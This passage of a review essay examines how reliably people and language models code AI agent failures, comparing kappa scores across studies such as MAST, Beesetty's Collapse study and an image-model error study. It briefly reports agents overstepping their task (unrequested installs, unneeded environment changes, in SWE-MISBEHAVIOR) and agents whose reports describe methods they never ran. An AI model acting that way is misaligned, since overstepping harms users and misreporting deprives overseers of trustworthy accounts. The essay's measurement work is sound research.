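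But the flagged steps probably also gave the clinicians more borderline cases than they would have met in ordinary traces. A majority of the clinicians rejected 48 of the 200 flags, and there were only 6 cases in which they found a failure the language model had missed.

The coders differed too. Zhu and colleagues describe both the two clinicians who read whole traces and the two who wrote the codebook as experts in medicine and AI, so they may have been the same people. The six recruits were probably more like the coders another hospital could find. As with MAST, agreement was lower in the test less closely tied to the codebook's development, but neither comparison can separate the effect of the coders from that of the cases.

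The order of the codes also changed between whole traces and single steps. Suppression of a correct minority view fell from joint first to eighth, and role mismatch rose from ninth to joint first. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.18, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.

Some of this variation is noise, since with 40 steps per code, a 95% interval for kappa would extend about 0.2 in either direction. The whole-trace figures come from more cases, but they can depend on just a few of them. The language model applied the codes to 14,400 cases and found suppression of a minority view in about 5%. At that rate, the 330 traces would contain about 17 examples, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean about four disagreements. Five more disagreements would have lowered it to 0.72. The language model found repetition in 98% of cases. If the clinicians marked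 it as often, only about five of the 330 traces were free of it, and its kappa of 0.73 depends on how they judged those few.

There is therefore little evidence for deciding which codes are the worst and should be dropped from this codebook. The exception is authority bias, which ranked last on whole traces and second to last on single steps.

### Agreement and changes to the codes

Three other studies show how differently researchers arrive at an agreement figure.

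*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of tools that write software tests from bug reports. Each test has to fail on the faulty code and pass once the bug is fixed. Two of the researchers separately sorted 435 failed attempts, starting with six codes and skipping any attempts that didn't fit. They then agreed on new codes, which brought the total to ten, and sorted the rest. A third researcher settled disagreements. The reported agreement is 0.953.

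That is very high for a codebook with categories as close as "Incorrect Input/Mock" and "Logical Failure". One reason may be that the researchers wrote the later codes to fit attempts they had already seen and could not place under the earlier ones. They then had no new attempts left for testing the finished codebook.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, studied general-purpose agents on 45 benchmarks in fields including programming, science and finance. Two people with experience in the relevant fields labelled 200 traces of failures on hard tasks, using 12 failure modes. Agreement between them, measured by pooled kappa, was 0.66. Six of the 12 failure modes had a kappa below 0.5, and Shi and colleagues merged these into "Others" when reporting how common each failure was.

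This is a reasonable way to avoid publishing unreliable counts. But half of the codes had missed a fairly low threshold, which a reader couldn't have guessed from the pooled figure of 0.66. The merged category is also hard to use, because two traces in it may have nothing in common except that coders disagreed about traces like them.

Shi and colleagues also combined two coders' labels, counting a failure as present if either coder had marked it. This rule misses few failures but includes both coders' false alarms. Suppose a failure mode occurs in 10% of traces, and two coders each recognise 90% of real examples and wrongly mark 2% of other traces, with independent errors. One coder alone would mark 10.8% of traces, close to the true rate. Under the either-coder rule, the two would mark 13.5%, and about a quarter of those would be false alarms. The rule distorts the count most where the coders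 agree least, because it counts every disagreement as a failure.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two agents each receive half of the information needed for a puzzle and have to solve it by exchanging messages. The researchers looked for four stages in each conversation: the agents ground their claims in the information supplied, at least one asks the other for specific facts, they combine their two halves before deciding, and the agent receiving an answer recomputes it. A language model labelled all the conversations, and the researchers also labelled 100 of them as a check. Kappa for one stage was only about 0.40.

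| Study | Cases and coders | Changes to the codes | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, development rounds | 15 traces, three coders | Revised during the rounds | 0.88 |
| MAST, unseen systems | Traces from new systems | None | 0.79 |
| Fei and colleagues | 50 traces, three experts | Revised over five rounds | 0.85 |
| Filippelli and colleagues | 435 failed tests, two researchers | Four codes added midway | 0.953 |
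| Zhu and colleagues, whole traces | 330 traces, two clinicians | None | 0.65 to 0.88 by code |
| Zhu and colleagues, single steps | 400 steps, three clinicians each | None | 0.41 to 0.76 by code |
| Shi and colleagues | 200 traces, two coders | Six codes merged for reporting | 0.66 pooled |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 conversations, checking a language model's labels | None | About 0.40 on one stage |

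The three highest overall agreement figures, 0.953, 0.88 and 0.85, all come from studies in which the coders were still changing the codes. The averages with settled codes are 0.79, 0.76 and 0.63. This gap is consistent with revision inflating agreement, but the studies also differ in material, coders and number of codes. For example, a failed software test may be easier to classify than a medical discussion.

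The team could test the written codebook directly with little work. After the last revision, the team and two outsiders who have only the codebook would code the same batch of new cases. The gap between the team's kappa and the outsiders' kappa would show how much of the team's agreement depended on decisions missing from the codebook.

### Visible artefacts and inferred reasoning

Fei and colleagues have another explanation for uneven agreement. Their experts found it easier to judge failures that leave a concrete artefact, such as a code file that contradicts the final report, than failures that depend on interpreting the agent's thinking. The researchers therefore have the least confidence in the codes under the heading "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability". This affects their main conclusion, which rests partly on those codes. They conclude that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop",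 meaning that the agents don't properly check their own results, revise them or question how they got there.

The explanation is plausible. A coder who suspects that a report misstates a result can compare it with the data file, and so can a colleague who disagrees. Coders can't check for authority bias this way. Zhu and colleagues define it as a decision-maker favouring an opinion because of who gave it, or because it is long and full of jargon, without verifying the medical facts. The trace may show that the final answer followed the radiologist, but to call this authority bias, a coder has to decide that the system would have treated the same argument differently if it had come from someone else. This code was among the least reliable in both tests of the medical codebook.

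Failed software tests can leave evidence that coders can inspect. Filippelli and colleagues describe an attempt that crashed because it used a database table it had never created. The execution record shows the crash and the missing table, so the coders didn't need a theory about the tool's reasoning to see what had gone wrong. The failures that Shi and colleagues discuss by name also leave something to inspect. They include syntax errors, missing files, bugs in algorithms and code that fails hidden tests.

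The same failure can be easy or hard to code depending on which artefacts researchers give the coders. Fei and colleagues point out that many failures leave no trace in an agent's report, for instance when the agent describes a method that its logs show it never ran. A coder who had the report but not the logs would have to guess whether the description was true.

Several results don't fit the explanation, though. In the medical study, Zhu and colleagues compare two codes that a coder can check directly against the task and the agent's reply (role mismatch and neglect of the input) with two that require more judgement (misread facts and failure to use specialist knowledge). On single steps, agreement was slightly higher for the directly checkable codes, with an average kappa of 0.76 against 0.71. On whole traces it was lower, at 0.75 against 0.85.

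Zhu and colleagues describe the clinicians' agreement on the two harder codes as relatively low, but both values, 0.72 and 0.71, are above the average of 0.63 for single steps. Agreement was lowest on three codes about how the system reached its final decision.

Role mismatch shows how coders can disagree about an apparently simple code. The codebook's example, a dermatologist assigned to read a chest X-ray, is unlikely to cause disagreement. But a whole trace can contain several agents with different roles, and a coder has to decide whether one poor choice is enough to mark the trace. It is also unclear whether a general doctor assigned to a specialist question counts as a mismatch. Kappa was a little higher when coders judged a single step, perhaps because they had fewer of these decisions to make.

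Coders agreed closely on "failure to use specialist knowledge" (kappa 0.88 on whole traces), even though the label sounds like a claim about the mind. The definition gives them specific behaviour to look for: an agent that plays a specialist but writes only generic medical text, or one that refuses a task because it takes its own title too literally. Clinicians may well recognise a generic answer in their field as quickly as programmers recognise a missing file.

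The conversations about split puzzles are harder to explain this way. All four stages that Sun and colleagues looked for, including the one with a kappa of about 0.40, are defined by text that appears in the messages. A conversation counts as containing a query if an agent asks something as specific as "what is the value of node K?" It counts as integrated if a message lists facts from both halves before the decisive claim.

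The figure may be low for at least two reasons. The definitions still leave room for judgement, since coders have to decide which claim was decisive, or whether "I checked your path and it works" amounts to recomputing it. The prevalence problem could also have lowered the figure, if one of the two answers was rare. The figure also isn't a clean measure of how well people agree with each other, because the 100 conversations served to check a language model's labels.

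None of these studies was designed to test the explanation. Researchers would have to sort their codes into visible and inferred before anyone coded a trace, then compare codes that occur about equally often, since a difference in kappa could otherwise come from how rare the failures are. For now, the evidence better fits the weaker claim that coders agree when the definition specifies what to look for and leaves few decisions once they have found it. An artefact often makes such a definition easier to write, but a good definition can also meet these conditions for a failure of reasoning.

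However, rewriting a code around a visible sign can change what it measures. In the puzzle study, an agent that recomputes an answer without showing its work would fail the re-derivation stage, even though it did what the stage is meant to capture. A code can also name a cause that coders can't see. When a tool wrote a test that ignored an explicit requirement to use a particular library, Filippelli and colleagues filed the failure under "Misunderstanding Function Logic From Natural Language". The coders could see that the requirement was missing from the test, but not whether the tool had misunderstood it, lost track of it or tried and failed to meet it. "Omits a stated requirement" would be a safer name for the code, with misunderstanding left as one possible cause to investigate.

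## Language models as coders

Reading traces takes people a long time. MAST's traces average more than 15,000 lines. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MAST, reports that six experts each spent over 20 hours on the first 150 traces. Settling disagreements about 15 traces took about ten more hours. Reading all 1,642 traces in the published dataset at the experts' pace would have taken about 1,300 person-hours, so Cemri and colleagues had a language model label them.

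Most large counts of AI failures are now made in a similar way, with people labelling a small sample and models labelling a much larger set. Fei and colleagues had experts label 50 traces and a model label all 800. Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, used a model to sort 30,000 answers and two people to label 300. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) used two models for 360 runs and two people for 12. Cemri and colleagues report that repeated steps account for 15.7% of failures, but that figure is based on one model's labels from one prompt. The evidence on whether people would have marked the same failures comes from comparing the model's labels with those people gave a small sample.

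### MAST's LLM coder

Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 each trace and the MAST definitions, then compared its labels with the experts' labels on held-out traces. Kappa was 0.58, and rose to 0.77 when they added a few human-labelled examples to the prompt. With the examples, o1 found 77% of the experts' labels, up from 62%, and the experts had also given 83% of the labels o1 gave, up from 68%.

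The written definitions were therefore not enough for this model, and the examples supplied part of what was missing. A new human coder might need examples too, but the comparison can't show that, because the experts had already discussed the codes at length.

When given examples, o1 misses almost a quarter of the failures that the experts mark, and a sixth of the failures it marks are wrong. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, so o1 marks about 92 failures for every 100 that the experts mark, but its counts for individual codes may be less accurate.

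The sample is too small to check the rarer categories, as it was for the human coders' agreement score of 0.88. The held-out traces came from a set of only 21 expert-labelled traces, and the published accuracy, precision and recall imply fewer than 50 labels across all 21. "Ignored Other Agent's Input" makes up 1.9% of the labels in the full dataset, so it would appear about once among them.

Other researchers nevertheless use the figure as a benchmark. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, reports its own 87.5% agreement on the main failure in each trace alongside MAST's 0.77. The two aren't comparable, because the first is raw agreement on one label per trace and the second is a kappa, which corrects for chance, across fourteen yes/no decisions. A kappa also applies only to the model, prompt and traces used to measure it, so agreement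 should be checked again if any of them changes.

### Overlapping codes and the order of tests

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure Compositional Collapse, a failure mode in which a model notices a required part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops or misapplies it. Beesetty ended up studying the LLM coder instead.

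Twelve models answered school mathematics problems across eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records. Claude Sonnet 5 coded all of them. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's full response, judged whether the response was right, and looked for evidence of three failure modes: Collapse; Reasoning Drift, in which correct early steps are followed by an error that spreads; and Format Instability, which applied to only one set of problems. Failures with no evidence of any of the three went into a leftover category.

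The coder could find evidence for several codes in the same response, but Beesetty wanted one label per failure. A simple program therefore checked the codes in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and used the first match. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models.

Of the 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one code, nearly always Collapse and Drift, because their definitions overlap. For example, a model that notes the new rate but calculates with the old one has both dropped a required part and made a late error after correct early steps. The program assigns such a case to whichever code it checks first.

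When Beesetty checked Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and it was the most common failure in three of them. The lower figure counts only the failures that fit Collapse and no other code, while the higher figure counts every failure that fit Collapse. With this kind of procedure, a code's share can fall anywhere between those two limits, and a reader can't tell where from a single percentage.

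Weak models increased the overlap. Four of the twelve got fewer than 10% of the problems right and contributed almost half the failures. Without them, 38.7% of failures still fitted more than one code. Claude Sonnet 5, which was grading its own work, was the only model whose most common failure didn't change with the order. Only 10.9% of its failures had overlapping evidence, against at least 30.5% for every other model. Its failures may be more distinct, or it may resolve ambiguous cases differently when it reads its own answers, and the study can't separate these explanations.

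Reporting every code that applies, as MAST does, avoids the problem of order but doesn't make the labels more accurate. Beesetty tested the labels separately.

### Is the code, the model or the prompt at fault?

Native speakers of the eleven languages judged 179 responses, with one reviewer per language. They saw the same question, correct answer and response as the LLM coder. They first said whether the answer was right. If it was wrong, they said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They did not see the name of the code or the LLM coder's decision.

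The reviewers and the LLM coder agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (κ = 0.932), but only slightly better than chance on whether it showed Collapse (κ = 0.093). Of the 142 answers that the reviewers judged wrong, both found Collapse in 38, neither found it in 34, the LLM coder alone found it in 56, and the reviewer alone found it in 14. Raw agreement was 50.7%, with 45.7% expected by chance, so the prevalence problem doesn't explain the low kappa.

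To check whether Collapse is too vague to use, Beesetty recruited a different native speaker for each language to judge the same 142 answers independently. On the 121 answers that received a definite judgment in both rounds, agreement between the two groups of people was 0.659 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.79).

| Coders compared on Collapse | Cases | κ |
|---|---|---|
| First-round and second-round reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
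| First-round reviewers and LLM coder | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second-round reviewers and LLM coder | 121 | 0.094 |
| First-round reviewers and LLM coder with human instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second-round reviewers and LLM coder with human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| LLM coder with original prompt and with human instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

The last three rows come from a further experiment, in which Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word and had it judge the 142 answers again. Its agreement with the second-round reviewers rose from 0.147 with the original prompt to 0.636 on the same 106 cases. It found Collapse about as often as people did. It agreed only weakly with its own earlier labels, so the prompt mattered far more than the choice of model.

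The two sets of instructions differed in four ways:

- The original prompt defined Collapse as a part that the model "noticed or invented" and then dropped, while the reviewers' definition covered only noticing.
- The original prompt asked for evidence of every failure mode in every response, which may encourage a coder to find some. The reviewers answered a single yes/no question about answers they had already judged wrong.
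- Only the reviewers had an example.
- Only the LLM coder had an explicit instruction to judge the response against the correct answer.

Beesetty changed all four at once, so nobody knows which change made the results worse. The 0.636 is also probably slightly too favorable, because it excludes the 15 of 121 cases that the model labeled unclear, which were probably among the harder ones.

The sequence of comparisons is useful for any failure code. If a person and a model disagree, the fault may lie in the code, the model or the prompt, and that comparison alone can't show which. The researcher next has a second person apply the code independently. If the two people also disagree, the code or its definition needs work. If they agree, the researcher can give the model the exact instructions they used. Better agreement with the model would then suggest that the old prompt was at fault, while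 continued disagreement would suggest that the model is.

Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, found much less benefit from changing the prompt. Four models coded 263 comments in which students explained whether a piece of program code was vulnerable. The nine codes included whether the comment names a variable and whether it mentions a possible attack. Average kappa was 0.37 when the prompt gave only the names of the codes, and adding definitions raised it to 0.42. Adding other people's labels lowered it to 0.35, and adding pairs of confusing examples with an explanation of each brought it back to 0.42.

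All four models received the same prompts, but with the last one their kappas ranged from 0.26 for GPT-5 to 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. At least part of the trouble therefore lay with the models or with how they handled the spreadsheets of comments. With one prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable, whatever it contained. (These models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.)

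Camporese and colleagues compare the models with a human kappa of about 0.97, but each human reviewer checked labels that another annotator had already given instead of coding the comments from scratch. That is an easier task, because it is easy to accept a plausible label. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap between people and models, and it doesn't establish that all nine codes are clear. The models also had an advantage, because their final scores covered only comments on which the people agreed.

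### A translation error that looked like a model failure

The disagreements in Beesetty's study went mostly in one direction. The LLM coder applied the Collapse label to 66.2% of the 142 wrong answers, 1.81 times the first-round reviewers' rate of 36.6%. The obvious interpretation is that the model applies the label too readily.

When Beesetty split the results by language, nearly all of the excess came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Telugu and Bengali appeared in only one round, which had two versions of the same problem. The LLM coder found Collapse 4.18 times as often as people did in that round, but only 1.17 times as often in the other rounds.

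The problem is to find what percentage of a group of dogs and puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies are spotted and the correct answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit "with spots", so a model that reads them correctly counts 99 spotted animals and answers 11%. All twelve models scored zero on this problem in both languages.

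The LLM coder compared those answers with 89% and concluded that the models had lost track of the spotted puppies. It recorded Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese responses, while human reviewers recorded it in 4 in the first round and 8 in the second. One second-round reviewer noted, without being asked, that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the problem never mentioned spots.

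Someone who trusted the label might have trained the models to keep track of details, when the actual repair was to restore two missing words in the translations. A second LLM coder might not have revealed the error. An automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation missed it because the number 13 was still there. That check did catch a similar error in a Chinese problem, where a missing quantity changed the answer from 40 empty apartments to 500.

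The mistranslation explains much of the LLM coder's excess, but not its poor agreement with people. Excluding the whole round still leaves kappa on Collapse at only 0.180.

### Beesetty's four checks

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares the rates of a failure mode across models.

- **Change the order.** If a program assigns one label by checking codes in sequence, run it again in another order. This needs no new labels.
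- **Report the overlap.** State how many failures fit more than one code.
- **Get human labels for the hard cases too.** The first reviews to come back covered six languages, mostly those in which the models did best. On these, the LLM coder and the reviewers found Collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), so the gap was invisible.
- **Trace one-sided disagreement to particular cases.** Read those cases before reporting the gap as a bias of the coder.

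The checks take little effort and make sense for most codebooks, but the evidence for them is narrow. The study tested one code, which Beesetty devised, with one LLM coder on school mathematics problems that had only eight distinct structures. The reviewers in both rounds saw the same example of Collapse, in which a model computed a quantity and then left it out of the last step. They may have agreed partly because they all looked for cases like it. A round with a different example would test this. Each language also had only one reviewer per round, and Beesetty reviewed the Telugu answers in the first round.

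Disagreement about individual cases doesn't necessarily change how models rank, either. Two coders can mark different failures and still find that the same model has the most. The study's 179 responses included too few from each model to test whether that happened.

### When two models agree

Researchers who lack human coders often compare two models' labels instead. If the models disagree, their labels may be unreliable. In *MAESTRO* (2026), which tests multi-agent systems, models given the same inputs and definitions attributed the same failures to different detailed causes, so a count from any one of them would have been hard to trust.

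Agreement is harder to interpret, because it shows that the wording leads these models to the same labels, but a description meant for people has to lead people to them too. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working from the original prompt, agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on Collapse at 0.333 but with the two groups of reviewers at only 0.064 and 0.090. Someone who compared only the two models would have seen modest agreement and no sign that people apply the code differently. The comparison couldn't expose the faulty prompt because both models used it.

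Models can also agree with one another more than people do. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had three models and a group of people judge explanations of software failures. The models were unanimous in nearly every case on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix, and people were unanimous less often. People were never unanimous on whether an explanation was brief enough, while the models passed about 90% of the explanations. The models' agreement on brevity probably reflects shared leniency more than a clear standard.

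Oladri and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They studied *quantization*, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and sorted the resulting answers with six codes. Two people coded 300 answers and agreed closely (κ = 0.906). All 21 disagreements were about whether a correct answer included enough reasoning, and they agreed perfectly on the four codes for wrong answers. Two passes by language models over another 600 answers agreed on 71.3% overall, but they hardly agreed on some of the codes for wrong answers.

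| Code | Two people (κ) | Two model passes (raw agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.85 | 90.3% |
| Correct answer with incomplete reasoning | 0.72 | 82.2% |
| Skips required steps | 1.00 | 80.6% |
| Accepts a false assumption | 1.00 | 38.8% |
| Continues past the right answer | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| One early error spreads | 1.00 | 0.0% |

In the table, the models did worst on three codes that people had no trouble with, and the code that people found hardest is among the models' best. This is nearly the reverse of what Oladri and colleagues say they expected and found, which is that the models had trouble where people did. Overlap between codes may partly explain the difference, because the model had to choose one code for each wrong answer, and a false assumption at the start is also an early error that spreads. By Beesetty's reasoning, since people agreed on these codes, the problem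 is more likely to be the model or the prompt than the codes themselves.

In one of the paper's main findings, quantizing the smallest model appeared to reduce spreading errors from 15.8% of wrong answers to almost none, while skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%. Oladri and colleagues mark the code for spreading errors as less certain. But if two model passes never agree on what counts as a spreading error, the apparent change could just mean that the LLM coder classified similar mistakes differently.

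A panel of models can also stand in for a second human coder. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) worked alone to sort 51 defects in a multi-agent system's written instructions into seven categories. Four models from different companies then classified 18 of the defects from short descriptions, and Calboreanu compared the panel's most common label with the original one. Agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for category (95% interval 0.56 to 1.00) and 0.46 for severity (95% interval 0.01 to 0.81).

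The severity figure is consistent with almost any level of agreement. The category figure is more encouraging, but it comes from a panel vote, which hides disagreement among the panel's members. On one disputed defect, only two of the four models had chosen the winning label. The models also worked from a summary of each defect, so they did not have to find the problem in the original files, which is often the harder part of coding. Calboreanu says the panel is no substitute for a human coder.

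The same paper compares the models with one another on five planted defects and reports kappas from 0.69 to 1.00. With so few cases, one different label can lower kappa from 1.00 to 0.76.

LLM coders can match people well on some codes. *EVIDENT* (2026) tests agents that operate computer screens, and checks whether each agent completed its task and whether the evidence supports what it reported. On 126 runs, three models agreed with human labels at 0.82 to 0.87, and about equally well with each other. In *Grounded Deliberations*, two models gave the same answer on 93% to 97% of runs when asked whether a robot had shared a piece of information late, never shared it, or shared it and been ignored. When they were asked whether the robots had reasoned wrongly from the evidence they had, their raw agreement was 80%, but kappa was only 0.17.

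Beesetty distinguishes judgements that a coder can verify, such as whether an answer is right, from those that need interpretation. These results mostly fit that distinction, though the reviewers' score of 0.659 on Collapse shows that people can apply an interpretive code fairly consistently. A model's poor performance on such a code is not enough reason to drop it.

### Rare violations

Raw agreement on rare failures is as misleading for LLM coders as for people. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model and a person each checked the same 100 conversations for failures on the user's side, and the person found them in ten. Raw agreement was 77%, but a coder that never reported a failure would have agreed with the person 90% of the time. Kappa was 0.142. Together, the agreement and kappa figures imply that the model caught four of the ten failures and raised 17 false alarms.

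*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents overstep their task, for example by installing software that nobody asked for. It compares the majority labels of three people on 200 runs with the labels of three models.

| Code | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads too few or too many files | 96.5% (κ 0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
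| Fails to do the task | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Makes unneeded changes to its environment | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Uses excessive resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas largely to the prevalence problem, and partly to the models' difficulty following long logs. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on the code about reading files, so there were enough examples for a good coder to do well. Its figures imply that the less common answer applied to about 14% of runs, so always giving the more common answer would have produced about 86% agreement, slightly more than the other two models achieved.

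Violations of the last two codes were rare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with people on only four runs for each code. If all three models were compared with the same human labels, its kappa can be slightly negative only if people flagged between one and three runs and the model flagged none of the same ones. The same calculation for Gemini-3-Flash gives about a dozen flags per code, none of which people agreed with. There were too few real violations to estimate how many the model would catch in a larger sample, but the false alarms are still errors.

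Do and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Flash as the coder for their main experiments, where it flagged unneeded changes to the environment in 53% of the runs in which one agent had to execute or test code. False alarms at the rate seen in the sample, about 7%, would explain little of that figure, but they could explain nearly all of the 7.5% flagged when the same agent, running on a different model, wrote code. People could check how many of these violations are real by reading 100 of the flagged runs, which would reveal far more about the coder's false alarms than another 200 runs drawn at random.

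## People writing their own descriptions of failures

The coders in the last two sections started from a codebook that already listed and named the failure modes. Describing failures without one is harder. When several people each write down, unaided, what the same errors have in common, their descriptions can differ or be wrong.

People working unaided can describe the same failures very differently, as an example from outside AI shows. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), Venkateshmurthy and a second person each labelled, in their own words, the same 168 faults that had stopped LaTeX documents from compiling. One used 22 labels and the other 120. Even after rules merged the synonyms into 18 categories, agreement between them (kappa) was only 0.34. The two worked at different levels of detail, and sometimes one named a symptom (an unknown command) where the other named its cause (a missing package).

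Those were people's mistakes rather than an AI system's, and nobody checked which wording was more accurate. Three years earlier, Johnson and colleagues had examined both problems in a controlled experiment on an image model. They asked several people to describe the same errors, then tested each description on photos that matched it.

### Sixty groups of photos

The researchers had trained the model, a ResNet-18, to recognise objects in everyday photos. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they made twelve groups of photos, four with an algorithm called Domino, four with another called PlaneSpot, and four by drawing at random from the photos in which the model had missed the object.

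Domino and PlaneSpot, two algorithms that had led earlier benchmarks, group photos that look alike and on which the model makes similar errors. Domino measures similarity with CLIP, a separate model that can compare images with text. PlaneSpot uses the tested model's internal representation of each photo and the model's confidence.

Fifteen computer science students each described twelve groups of photos without knowing how the researchers had made the groups. Each group received three descriptions, for a total of 180. The students first saw 40 ordinary photos of the object, then 20 photos from each group with the model's errors outlined in red. They had to write one description that fitted as many of the 20 as possible, mark the photos it fitted, and rate how hard it was to write.

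The random groups served as a baseline. Reading one is like scrolling through unsorted errors looking for a pattern, which a developer can do without an algorithm. If people write equally good descriptions from random errors, the clustering hasn't helped them.

### Checking the descriptions

Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photos of the object by similarity to a description, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. For "people feeding a giraffe", they required a person in the photo and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. They checked such rules against the photos that the student had marked, and they judged photos without knowing how often the model had failed on them.

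A description counted as correct if the performance gap exceeded 20 percentage points. In the main analysis, the researchers measured the gap against the 100 photos that CLIP ranked closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli", rather than against all photos of the object. They did this because CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views, which are usually easier for the model.

Whether a description passes depends heavily on which photos are used for comparison. The model recognised broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photos but in 88% of CLIP's top 100. If it recognised broccoli in 60% of the photos that match a description, the description would pass because that is 28 points below the top 100, even though it is 2 points above the average for all broccoli photos. For skis, the bias went the other way, with 62% recognised in the top 100 and 74% overall.

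The researchers repeated the analysis using all photos of the object as the comparison set. They also did this with a different search, which ranked photos by how much better they matched the description than the object's name alone.

| Source of the group | Main analysis | Same search, compared with all photos | Different search, compared with all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% correct | 53% | 89% |
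| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All groups | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino came first and random errors last in all three analyses, so the order of the methods is fairly secure. The percentages are not secure, because they depend on how the descriptions are checked. The finding that about half of the descriptions were correct holds for only one reasonable way of checking them.

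The main analysis also leaves out 44 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photos for each. Of the remaining 136 descriptions, 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct among all 180 would be 39% if the 44 were all wrong and 63% if they were all right. The excluded descriptions probably differ from the rest, since very specific descriptions match few photos. Some may describe rare failure modes, which this method can't test without a larger photo collection.

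The matching photos also came from the same test set as the groups, and the paper describes no step that removed photos the student had already seen. Repeated photos would tend to favour the description, because the groups contained so many errors. This might have helped Domino most, since it groups photos with CLIP, which the researchers also used to search for matches. A stricter test would take the matching photos from a separate set.

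### What the random errors add

Students were correct 49% of the time with PlaneSpot and 35% of the time with random errors. At most 14 points of the 49% can therefore be credited to PlaneSpot, and a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Even that test treated the descriptions as independent, although they came from 15 people and 60 groups, so the real uncertainty is larger than reported.

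Some of the correct descriptions of random errors probably came from real weak spots that showed up among those errors, but others may have been guesses. Without seeing any errors, a person could guess that a model will miss skis hidden in deep snow. The experiment can't separate these explanations. To do so, researchers could show another group of participants only ordinary photos of the object and ask them to write down where they expect the model to fail.

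The random-error baseline measures whether grouping the errors helps people, while the shuffled-label control proposed in the first section measures how strong a pattern can look by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) built a shuffled-label control into a procedure called JANUS. It takes a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether an input is long, and compares a language model's error rates on examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels across the examples and repeats the comparison. A property counts as a pattern only if its original difference in error rates meets a threshold set using the shuffled comparisons.

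### Coherent groups and correct descriptions

A group of photos is *coherent* if one description fits most of them. Earlier researchers had often treated coherence as a sign that an algorithm was useful, and by this measure both algorithms did well. On average, students marked 12.9 of the 20 photos in Domino's groups as fitting their description, 12.8 in PlaneSpot's and 8.8 in groups of random errors. They also found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than the random ones.

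But the number of photos that fitted a description hardly predicted whether it was correct. For the algorithms' groups, the rank correlation between that number and the performance gap was 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Domino's groups also led to far more correct descriptions than the other algorithm's, even though the two algorithms' groups were equally coherent.

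Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is the design of the algorithms, which look for groups of similar photos that the model mostly gets wrong. Such a group can therefore be unrepresentative of all the photos that fit its description, as the slice of missed stop signs was in the invented collection where snow made no difference to the model.

This explanation is fairly convincing, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They could have taken all the photos that fit a group's description and compared the model's accuracy on those inside the group with its accuracy on those outside it. If the algorithms do pick out the errors, accuracy should be much higher outside the group.

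The instructions may also have weakened the correlation. Students had to write descriptions that fit as many photos as possible, which rewards broad descriptions. For example, if a model misses giraffes only when a zebra is standing in front of them, "giraffes with zebras" will fit more photos in a noisy group than "giraffes partly hidden by a zebra". But the broader description also fits many photos that the model gets right, so its performance gap is smaller. A student who wrote it would score higher on coherence and lower on correctness than one who wrote the narrower description, even though both had noticed the same weakness.

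The calculation included fewer than 90 descriptions, so a true correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and correctness is still possible. Even at that strength, coherence would be much too weak a signal to replace a test on matching photos.

### Three people, three descriptions

The students often disagreed about what a group showed. Of the algorithms' 40 groups, all three students gave the same description for 10 (25%), two agreed for 18 (45%), and all three differed for 12 (30%). One group that all three described the same way showed broccoli on pizza.

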